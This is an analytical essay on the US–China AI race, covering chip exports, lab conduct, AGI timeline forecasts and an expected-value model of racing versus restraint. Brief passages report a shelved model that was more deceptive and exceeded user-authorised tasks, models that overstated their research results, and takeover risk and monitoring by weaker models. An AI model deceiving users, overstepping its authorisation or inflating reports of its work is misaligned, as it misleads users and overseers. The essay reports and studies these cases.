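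These rough numbers leave out any chips AMD delivered and rely on production forecasts from October 2025. The forecast for China has some independent support. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on very aggressive assumptions. That would be about 174,000 B300-equivalents, close to the institute's figure for all Chinese companies. Raw processing power may also understate the H200's value. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese laboratories could use Hopper chips to build training clusters as capable as American ones for 50 per cent more money, an extra cost that the Chinese government might partly cover.

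### Reasons to sell the chips

Most of supporters' arguments for exports are compatible with wanting the United States to stay ahead, but fewer with the claim that a safety law would make it lose the race.

According to the argument from dependence, Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips won't buy Huawei's, so Huawei will earn less and improve more slowly. The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei is limited by supply, because export controls on chipmaking equipment prevent it from meeting even existing demand. It also says Beijing can guarantee Huawei customers by keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure. Alexander adds that China has wanted technological independence for decades and would use American chips while developing its own.

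Events in 2026 mostly supported the critics. Washington had allowed the sale of H200s to China, but Beijing let them in only case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). A supporter of exports could answer that years of American restrictions had taught China not to rely on Nvidia, and that earlier sales would have worked better. China's leading developers still relied mainly on Nvidia chips, however, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

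Alexander expects China's effort to make its own chips to take about a decade, so even if dependence works, weakening Huawei now would not bring a benefit until the 2030s. The policy makes sense for someone who thinks the contest will last 20 years, but not for someone who thinks superintelligence will settle it by 2029, because it would give China computing power during the decisive years in return for an advantage that comes too late.

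Market share is a simpler reason to sell chips to China. Nvidia earns money there, and an adviser such as David Sacks, who wants the world to run on American technology, has good reason to support the sales. Sacks disliked the Biden administration's limits on chip sales, which fits the reading that he is consistently sceptical of transformative AI. But a law that adds 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training the largest models is unlikely to lose America a world market, and it doesn't apply to chipmakers.

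Doubt that AGI is near is also a reason to allow chip exports. If AI will spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, a few hundred thousand chips won't decide the competition, and neither will a few months of safety testing. Someone who defends chip sales this way can't consistently claim that such a delay would be fatal.

Alexander discusses two further arguments. The first is that a shortage of chips forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. He reports that people drop this argument at once when he replies that safety laws a hundred times stricter should then make American engineers more efficient too. The second is that a very large American lead would frighten China into a crash programme, so America should keep its lead modest. Katzke and Futerman's warning about preventive war makes this argument stronger than Alexander allows. But anyone who wants a modest lead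 can't object to a safety law on the grounds that it might make the lead smaller.

A person could consistently oppose a licensing system that would delay every model by three months and accept the limited H200 sales of 2026, because the delay could damage the American lead more than the sales would. But it is contradictory to say that a 2 per cent cost would make the United States lose the race and then support selling China the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell.

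### China's conduct

China limited imports of Nvidia's H200 even though its companies were short of chips. In 2025 it had also barred them from buying the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip. A government that expected a decisive race within a few years would buy every H200 it could get. China's restrictions are therefore evidence against Bessent's description of it as a rival that will stop for nothing, and they fit Alexander's view that most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence.

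The evidence is far from conclusive. The Institute for Progress suggests that the 2025 ban may have been a bargaining move to get better chips. Chinese officials may fear that Washington could cut off supplies again, which would give them good reason to support Huawei even in a short race. Companies that keep their chips in Malaysia or Singapore can still train models on them.

### Whether safety advocates support chip controls

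Many people who warn about superintelligence want to keep chips and weights away from dictatorships, as they would if they also believed that superintelligence would give its owner great power. They include Dario Amodei and the AI Futures Project. Alexander cites a Washington Examiner article that credits "effective altruists", members of a charitable movement concerned about AI, with some of the strongest bills to protect the American lead. Safety advocates also want location tags on chips, which would help governments catch smugglers now and monitor a future pause.

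Alexander belongs to the group he is praising, but the public record supports him on chips. Support for chip controls is still weak evidence that a campaigner takes the race seriously, because someone who wants AI to advance more slowly everywhere has a reason to restrict China's chips even if they regard the race as a sales pitch. Better evidence comes from positions that a safety advocate would otherwise be reluctant to take, such as Lifland's plan to resume American development if talks with China fail. Some people who call for cooperation on safety do oppose the controls, including the Cairo Review essayist who called AGI's timing speculative.

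### Whether laboratories slow down

Laboratories that warn of catastrophe can act on the warning by withholding models that do poorly in safety tests. OpenAI has done so at least once. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users authorised. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

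OpenAI risked losing customers to rivals by holding back the release. But a company with no fear of superintelligence might have done the same, because an assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The delay was also short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Holding back a release doesn't slow research either, and people who fear an intelligence explosion expect it to begin inside a laboratory, among models that the public may never use.

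Anthropic kept releasing models after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. By 18 November, its Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the two models that Artificial Analysis ranked above Google's newest (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Critics can fairly point out that Anthropic is still improving and selling AI while fearing that it could take over the internet within a year.

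Amodei proposed that companies slow down together and never promised that Anthropic would do so alone. He did promise that it would open itself to outside evaluators immediately. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic therefore carried out the part of the plan that depended only on itself, which was also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

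A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race because it expects the others to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last set of payoffs, which they wrote for countries, shows how. Restraint is worth 5 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it doesn't, while racing is worth 3 or 1. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is better only when

5*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3.

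A company may be willing to hold back only if it expects all its rivals to do the same, which is less likely when there are several. If it has three rivals, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all three do is only about 22 per cent. The company will then race, and from outside it will look just like one that never wanted to stop. A sincere company would naturally ask governments for a binding agreement, but an insincere one could ask too if it expected them to refuse.

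Spending is just as hard to interpret. Google and Microsoft are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, which may be because they expect superintelligence, see demand for cloud services, or fear that a competitor will take their customers. A small enforcement budget at BIS may reflect lobbying by chip companies, as Alexander suspects, or Congress's habit of underfunding agencies that few voters have heard of.

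The vote on the defence bill will have the same problem. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and legislators who say that safety rules would make the US lose the AI race may vote for this one simply to fund the armed forces. Their votes therefore may not show where they stand on chip sales to China.

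## What forecasts say about when transformative AI will arrive

Published forecasts of when AI will outperform human experts at almost all mental work range from 2027 to the middle of the century. An official can cite a real forecast with an early date when asking for data centres and another with a late date when opposing a safety law. But the forecasters answered different questions, and some have been much more accurate than others. Taken together, their forecasts support a probability of roughly 15 to 45 per cent that AI will reach this level by the end of 2028, and 30 to 70 per cent by the end of 2035.

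### The latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts some of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

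The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts. It also surveys "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on geopolitical questions. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel answered questions between 20 April and 11 May. The institute's definition of AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

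- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert put the chance of it happening at 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047.

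The panel also rated how much AI would change society by 2040, which is closer to the definition of transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 24 per cent chance that AI would be as significant as agriculture and an 11 per cent chance that it would be as significant as the rise of humans. The total, 35 per cent, is higher than the chance they gave of AGI by about the same date, so some apparently expect AI to transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

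On the forecasting website Metaculus, about 1,800 people have predicted when someone will announce the first "general AI system". Around the start of 2026, their combined estimate was August 2032. To qualify, a single system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, do well on academic and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. A system that could replace every office worker would still not qualify if it couldn't control a robot to build the car.

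### How the wording changes the date

The clearest evidence on the effect of wording comes from the 2023 expert survey that Rendall and colleagues cite. In that survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers to assume that science continued without disruption and consider two milestones: machines outperforming humans at every task, and every occupation becoming fully automatable.

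| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation is fully automatable | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two medians are 69 years apart, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the later date to the time needed to deploy AI in the economy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers were estimating when jobs would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. People may find it harder to imagine a machine surgeon or judge than a machine that performs unspecified "tasks".

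The analysts' choices also affect the result. Each researcher gave three answers about a milestone, each pairing a year with a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

Definitions matter less to people who expect a fast takeoff. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the AI Futures Project, had a median of late 2029 for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers, and December 2030 for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the next few years, describes AI going from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. Changing the milestone moves these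 forecasters' dates by a year or so, whereas it could move the dates given by researchers in the 2023 survey by a lifetime.

A forecast that doesn't define its terms can be used to support almost any argument. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade this prediction, since the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich does grade his predictions publicly, and judged two of the previous year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong. But at the end of 2027 an enthusiast could call the AGI prediction correct by citing AI's mathematical proofs, while a sceptic could call it wrong because offices still employ people.

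Someone can use the same freedom to switch forecasts while appearing consistent. A speaker might tell a committee that AI will surpass human researchers in 2027, then tell a reporter that experts don't expect full automation until 2116. The first forecast is from November 2026 and covers one occupation, while the second is from 2023 and covers all occupations.

Even professionals misread such figures. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel because of a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, not the probability that it would happen.

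### How the methods work and how they have fared

Metaculus combines many people's forecasts on questions with written rules, and forecasters can revise their answers as news arrives. This works best when questions resolve soon and people learn from their mistakes. Around the start of 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the year's highest score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, to be 91.4 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That was a good forecast, but forecasters have not yet had a resolved question about AGI to learn from.

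Expert panels gather reasons as well as numbers, and asking the same people again shows whether they are changing their minds. But panels have been slow to anticipate AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the chance that AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was put at 2.3 per cent by superforecasters and 8.6 per cent by experts. AI did so in July 2025. In spring 2026 the institute's experts predicted that by December the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

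*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many forecasts with what happened. It finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in showing that short timelines were reasonable, though he also lists his own misses, most of which underestimated the pace of progress. Forecasters have underestimated what AI can do more than how fast it changes the economy, since Todd and most others were right that it would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

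Surveys show the range of opinion among AI researchers, but people who build AI aren't necessarily good at predicting it. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and its AI agents had found the solution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person could hold that opinion about policy with either a short or a long timeline.

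Trend extrapolation assumes that the growth of something measurable will continue. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in spring 2024 to over 70 per cent by autumn 2025. If the trend continues, AI's success rate on most text-based tasks will reach 88 to 97 per cent by 2030. But the workers judged whether the results were minimally sufficient, a much lower standard than beating nine professionals out of ten.

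The choice of trend also matters. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extended AI companies' revenue growth until revenue reached $100 trillion a year, about the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI, so the group preferred other measures. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the time remaining is

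*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, *U* was 20 and *d* was 5, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028. A METR study had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought those figures were too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. If *u* is 1.2, the same formula gives 33 months, or May 2029. The result depends heavily on numbers that the group has to estimate partly from programmers' opinions of their own speed.

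Scenario writers describe one possible future in enough detail for readers to check it against events. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year, although their medians were later. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. But many people remember it as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027.

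In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. Progress varied widely between measures. As the blog Second Thoughts pointed out, the group's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was only 17 per cent of the prediction, while company revenue later overtook the scenario's forecast. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the group admits doesn't seem to have happened.

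Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median date for AGI as 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 in August 2025, and December 2030 by January 2026. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his date for replacing software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, he put the chance of AI surpassing top experts by the end of 2027 at 23 per cent. By November the group's range was 35 to 65 per cent. Revising a forecast after new evidence is reasonable, but a probability that can double in three months should not be treated as precise.

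### Evidence from late 2026

The November revision was mainly a response to a METR report. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration as large as METR's figures implied.

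Lifland and colleagues then tried several extrapolations, most of which dated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher to between early 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself. If those figures exaggerate AI's contribution, several of the dates will be too early.

Evidence from pretraining also suggests that progress has accelerated. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and training, would suggest a slowdown.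 However, the data come from one company, and loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean that useful abilities are improving seven times faster.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings, which could be too generous.

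An experiment by Epoch AI points the other way. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

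These findings can all be true. An AI that runs experiments and fixes code can lead a large share of a laboratory's work without having the laboratory's best ideas. If new ideas are the bottleneck, progress may stay at twice its old speed or slow down again. But AI could accelerate progress much further before it matches the best researchers if the bottleneck is running experiments. Before the recent evidence, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that the next few years would fit six years of progress into two, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That would be three times the pace of 2018 to 2024, which is the top of the range that METR considers plausible for Anthropic today.

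### Why a median is not a deadline

A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster whose median is 2050 could give the event a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. More uncertain forecasters usually put more probability on both very early and very late dates. In January 2026, for example, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence about a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and about a 10 per cent chance of arriving after 2195. That forecast is extremely uncertain, but its uncertainty does not make superintelligence in the next few years too improbable to plan for.

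The opposite mistake is to treat the earliest plausible date as the expected one. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. "As soon as" marks the early end of a range, but a government could mistake 2027 for the expected date.

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, written for the national-security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) criticised Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI could arrive by 2027. He cited surveyed researchers, whose median forecasts were about 2060 for automating work such as AI research and after 2100 for automating all labour. He warned that leaders who believed in an imminent, decisive race could justify almost anything, and argued that an extra decade would give people time to work on safety and build trust between countries.

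Those dates give a one-sided picture of what researchers believed. The 2023 survey's median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, earlier than the 2060 date for a single occupation. Respondents also gave that milestone a 10 per cent chance by 2027, the Aschenbrenner date that Kannegieter was discussing. A 10 per cent chance of a decisive event within three years would justify some preparation, though perhaps not nationalising laboratories.

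Much of Kannegieter's technical case is also out of date. He argued that language models couldn't reason, and cited a top score of 43 per cent on the original ARC puzzles, compared with a human average of 84 per cent. Little more than two years later, a model scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles, and AI has now solved maths problems that had gone unsolved for generations. His prediction that an AI doing research would build fabrications into its work has held up better, since the models in Epoch AI's test did exaggerate their results.

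Kannegieter nevertheless passes the test for selective belief, because he used the long timeline to oppose emergency measures of both kinds, including curbs on foreign researchers and bans on certain large models. He also wanted safety research to continue. However, he wrongly treated a distant median as settling what could happen in the next three years.

### Probabilities for 2028, 2030 and 2035

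Applying a forecast to both arguments requires probabilities for particular dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives enough detail to calculate them roughly. Its median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore about

0.80 × 0.25 = 20 per cent.

The same multiplication gives 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the panel's overall chance doesn't reach 50 per cent until about 2057. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different experts.)

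The panel's figures don't show how the first 20 per cent is spread over the years before 2039. Spreading it evenly gives about 4 per cent by the end of 2028, 7 per cent by 2030 and 15 per cent by 2035. A curve that starts low and rises, fitted to the 2039 and 2050 figures, gives less than 1, about 3 and about 12 per cent for the same dates. The midpoints are 2, 5 and 14 per cent.

The panel's numbers are too low to use alone, because it answered before the acceleration of late 2026 and its members have often underestimated AI. The AI Futures Project's numbers are also risky to use alone, because they changed sharply in three months and depend heavily on estimates about one company. The middle of the group's November range is a 50 per cent chance before 2028. If we assume that this chance rises to 60 per cent by the end of 2028, 75 per cent by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2035, we can average the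 two forecasts with different weights.

| Forecast for AGI | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel alone | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| Three-quarters panel, one-quarter AI Futures Project | 17% | 23% | 32% |
| Equal weight | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| One-quarter panel, three-quarters AI Futures Project | 46% | 58% | 67% |
| AI Futures Project alone | 60% | 75% | 85% |

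The three middle rows are defensible choices for someone who isn't sure which group to believe. Metaculus's median of August 2032 for a general AI system provides a rough check. If the system has the same chance of arriving each year from December 2026 onwards, that median implies probabilities of about 20, 35 and 61 per cent, all of which fall between the second and fourth rows.

The averaged forecasts use two definitions that don't match exactly. The AI Futures Project's definition requires AI to beat top experts, which is harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional, but it doesn't require the system to be on sale or to cost less than a set amount. The probabilities for superintelligence would be much lower for anyone who expects a slow takeoff.

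The AI Futures Project also assumes in its forecasts that development continues as fast as is technically possible. A law or treaty that slowed AI would make the early dates less likely. So someone who uses these probabilities to argue for a slowdown can't use them unchanged to describe what happens after the slowdown begins. A supporter of racing can't use them unchanged to measure the threat from China either, because they are estimates of when the first such system will exist anywhere, not when China will have one.

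## One forecast applied to both questions, with numbers

Whether a country should race to build transformative AI depends on more than the probability of such AI. It also depends on how much racing would improve the chance of winning, how much it would add to the chance of catastrophe, and how much each outcome matters. A short formula can combine estimates of these quantities and show what happens when someone uses one probability for the benefits of racing and another for its dangers, though it can't determine whether the estimates are right.

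### The formula

Suppose a government is choosing a policy for a fixed period, such as the years through 2030. It can race, developing AI as fast as possible, or choose restraint, accepting some delay for safety. Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives in that period. If it arrives, the country may win the contest with its rival, a gain of *B*, and the technology may cause a catastrophe, a loss of *L*.

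Under restraint, let the chance of winning be *v* and the chance of catastrophe *r*. Racing raises the first to *v* + *w* and the second to *r* + *c*. Each policy also has effects that come whether or not transformative AI arrives, such as income from better chatbots or the cost of writing safety reports. Call these *k*₁ for racing and *k*₂ for restraint. The expected values are

racing: *p* × [(*v* + *w*) × *B* − (*r* + *c*) × *L*] + *k*₁

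restraint: *p* × [*v* × *B* − *r* × *L*] + *k*₂

Subtracting the second from the first, and writing *k* for *k*₁ − *k*₂, gives the net value of racing:

*p* × (*w* × *B* − *c* × *L*) + *k*.

The government should race if this is positive and hold back if it is negative.

The probability *p* multiplies the gain from winning and the loss from catastrophe equally, so changing it doesn't change which is larger. If *k* is zero, racing is better whenever *w* × *B* is larger than *c* × *L*, whether *p* is 5 or 95 per cent. A higher *p* only increases the expected loss from choosing wrongly. If *k* isn't zero, *p* also determines how much the contest and the catastrophe together matter relative to the ordinary effects.

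Someone who argues that we have to race, or that we have to stop, because superintelligence is three years away has therefore left out most of the argument.

### A worked example

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose racing raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points (*w* = 0.10) and the chance of catastrophe by 3 (*c* = 0.03). Winning is worth 1, a catastrophe costs 3, and *k* is zero. If *p* is 0.5, the net value of racing is

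0.5 × (0.10 × 1 − 0.03 × 3) = +0.005.

The table changes the probabilities and *k* but leaves everything else alone.

| Speaker | *p* for winning | *p* for catastrophe | *k* | Net value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent believer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.005 |
| Race-only believer | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | +0.0455 |
| Danger-only believer | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Consistent believer who counts a side cost of racing | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
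| Consistent sceptic who counts the same cost | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |
| Speaker with openly different thresholds | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.023 |

The decision is close for the consistent believer. If racing added 4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe instead of 3, the result would fall to −0.01 and the government should hold back. So a careful government would work on better estimates of *w* and *c*.

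The race-only believer doesn't see the decision as close, because the case for racing looks nine times as strong as it should. Using a forecast of 0.05 instead of 0.5 for the catastrophe question has the same effect as treating a catastrophe as only a tenth as bad. This person would keep racing until it added 33 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, when the correct limit is about 3.3. The danger-only believer makes the opposite mistake and would refuse to race unless racing raised the chance of winning by 90 points. Each would defend the resulting policy with great confidence, entirely because of the mismatched probabilities.

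In the two rows with a side cost, the decision to race can legitimately depend on *p*. If racing has a small cost whether or not transformative AI arrives, such as higher electricity bills, it is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.001 / 0.01, or 10 per cent. The defensible forecasts for the end of 2028 run from roughly 15 to 45 per cent, which would favour racing in this example, but the expert panel's forecast alone, about 2 per cent, would not. People who agree about everything except the date can therefore disagree about policy without being selective.

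The speaker in the last row says that winning and catastrophe require different levels of AI, which is a coherent reason for weighing the two arguments differently. If catastrophe requires the more advanced system, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 imply a 60 per cent chance that the more advanced system arrives in the same period once the lesser one does, a figure the speaker can defend or revise. To justify the race-only believer's 0.5 and 0.05 in the same way, someone would have to claim that AI strong enough to beat China has only a one-in-ten chance of becoming strong enough to escape control.

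Different thresholds also affect *B*. AI that arrives sooner because it is less powerful should bring a smaller prize than lasting domination. If the prize is worth half as much, the last row becomes

0.5 × 0.10 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.03 × 3 = −0.002,

and the case for racing disappears.

### What the formula leaves out

The values of *w* and *c* depend on how the rival responds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that most of the dangers of a race exist even if only the adversary races, but that a country's own conduct affects whether it does. The example's numbers could be an average of two very different situations.

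| If the country holds back, its rival | *w* | *c* | *w* × *B* − *c* × *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races anyway | 0.18 | 0.01 | +0.15 |
| Holds back too | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.13 |

If the two responses are equally likely, *w* averages 0.10 and *c* averages 0.03, as before. If the rival has a 60 per cent chance of holding back, the net value of racing with *p* at 0.5 falls from +0.005 to −0.009, so a ten-point change in a guess about Beijing reverses the decision. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a game-theoretic model of the race to include shared risks such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. In the sabotage regime that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a country would gain less from racing because rivals would disrupt the leader's project, and *c* would have to include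 the risk of escalation.

The size of *w* also depends on the kind of restraint. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States might lose little or no speed overall from a slowdown. As AI improves, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers in its economy or armed forces. If America keeps its large advantage in computing power, *w* would be small for a moderate slowdown. It would be larger if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and American companies couldn't. Parrack discusses both possibilities.

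People also disagree about *B* and *L*. According to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, winning the AI race doesn't guarantee a country any economic, social or military benefit unless it has a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI would lead to profit or success in war. A government that considers defeat by a rival exactly as bad as a catastrophe would set *L* equal to *B*, which raises the example's result from +0.005 to +0.035. Someone who counts every future generation that extinction would prevent might set *L* at 100, which lowers the result to −1.45. They disagree about morality, so a forecast can't settle the matter.

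Timelines complicate the claim that *p* can't be used to choose between the two stakes. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), two researchers compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. One of them guesses that the United States would have a 95 per cent chance of beating China to AGI in the first world, 80 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. A country with a 95 per cent chance of winning can add at most 5 percentage points to it by going faster, though it could lose far more by stopping. The usual case for acceleration assumes both a very early date and a close race, but on these guesses the race is least close in the earliest scenario.

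The researchers also expect the risk of an AI takeover to be higher on short timelines, because takeoff would probably be faster and developers would have less chance to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. But they note that today's methods may be unusually safe, because models trained on human writing already understand human values deeply. They call many of their numbers "illegible guesses" and say that on another day they might have ranked the timelines differently.

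If *w* and *c* vary with the date, a speaker has to calculate each period separately and add the results. Suppose that *w* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.04 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2028, and that they are 0.10 and 0.02 if it arrives between 2029 and 2035. The bracket in the formula is then −0.07 for the early period and +0.04 for the later one. Giving the expert panel and the AI Futures Project equal weight puts 31 per cent on the early period and 19 per cent on the later one:

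0.31 × (−0.07) + 0.19 × 0.04 ≈ −0.014.

The panel alone puts about 2 per cent on the early period and 12 per cent on the later one, which gives about +0.003. The forecast changes the decision here, but only because the speaker has said how the date affects the contest and the danger, and has used the same dates for both.

Finally, the formula uses the same *p* for both policies, although racing is meant to bring the technology sooner. If the calculation covers only a short period, restraint might prevent a catastrophe or postpone it beyond that period. A speaker who counts postponement as a benefit has to say what people would do with the extra time.

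### What each timeline commits a speaker to

A timeline also sets a deadline for everything a country wants to have ready. In the table below, "short" means transformative AI arrives by the end of 2028, "medium" means between 2029 and 2035, and "long" means after 2035. The last column lists measures worth taking in all three cases.

| | Short | Medium | Long | Holds up under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
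| **Chips** | Stop sales that would help a rival before 2029, and catch smugglers now | Keep controls, but prepare for a rival that makes its own chips | Weigh each control against the chip industry it encourages abroad | Records of where advanced chips go, and staff to check them |
| **Security** | Protect existing model weights with whatever companies can install in months | Build data centres that can resist a determined state | Improve defences throughout the economy | Stronger defences against theft and cyberattack |
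| **Testing** | Test models before laboratories use them internally, with existing methods | Train independent testers and agree on standards | Concentrate on particular uses, such as medicine | Shared test standards and access for outside evaluators |
| **Regulation** | Use existing powers, and pass simple rules for stopping a dangerous project | Write a licensing law that takes effect at a stated level of ability | Rely on product liability and rules for each industry | Transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
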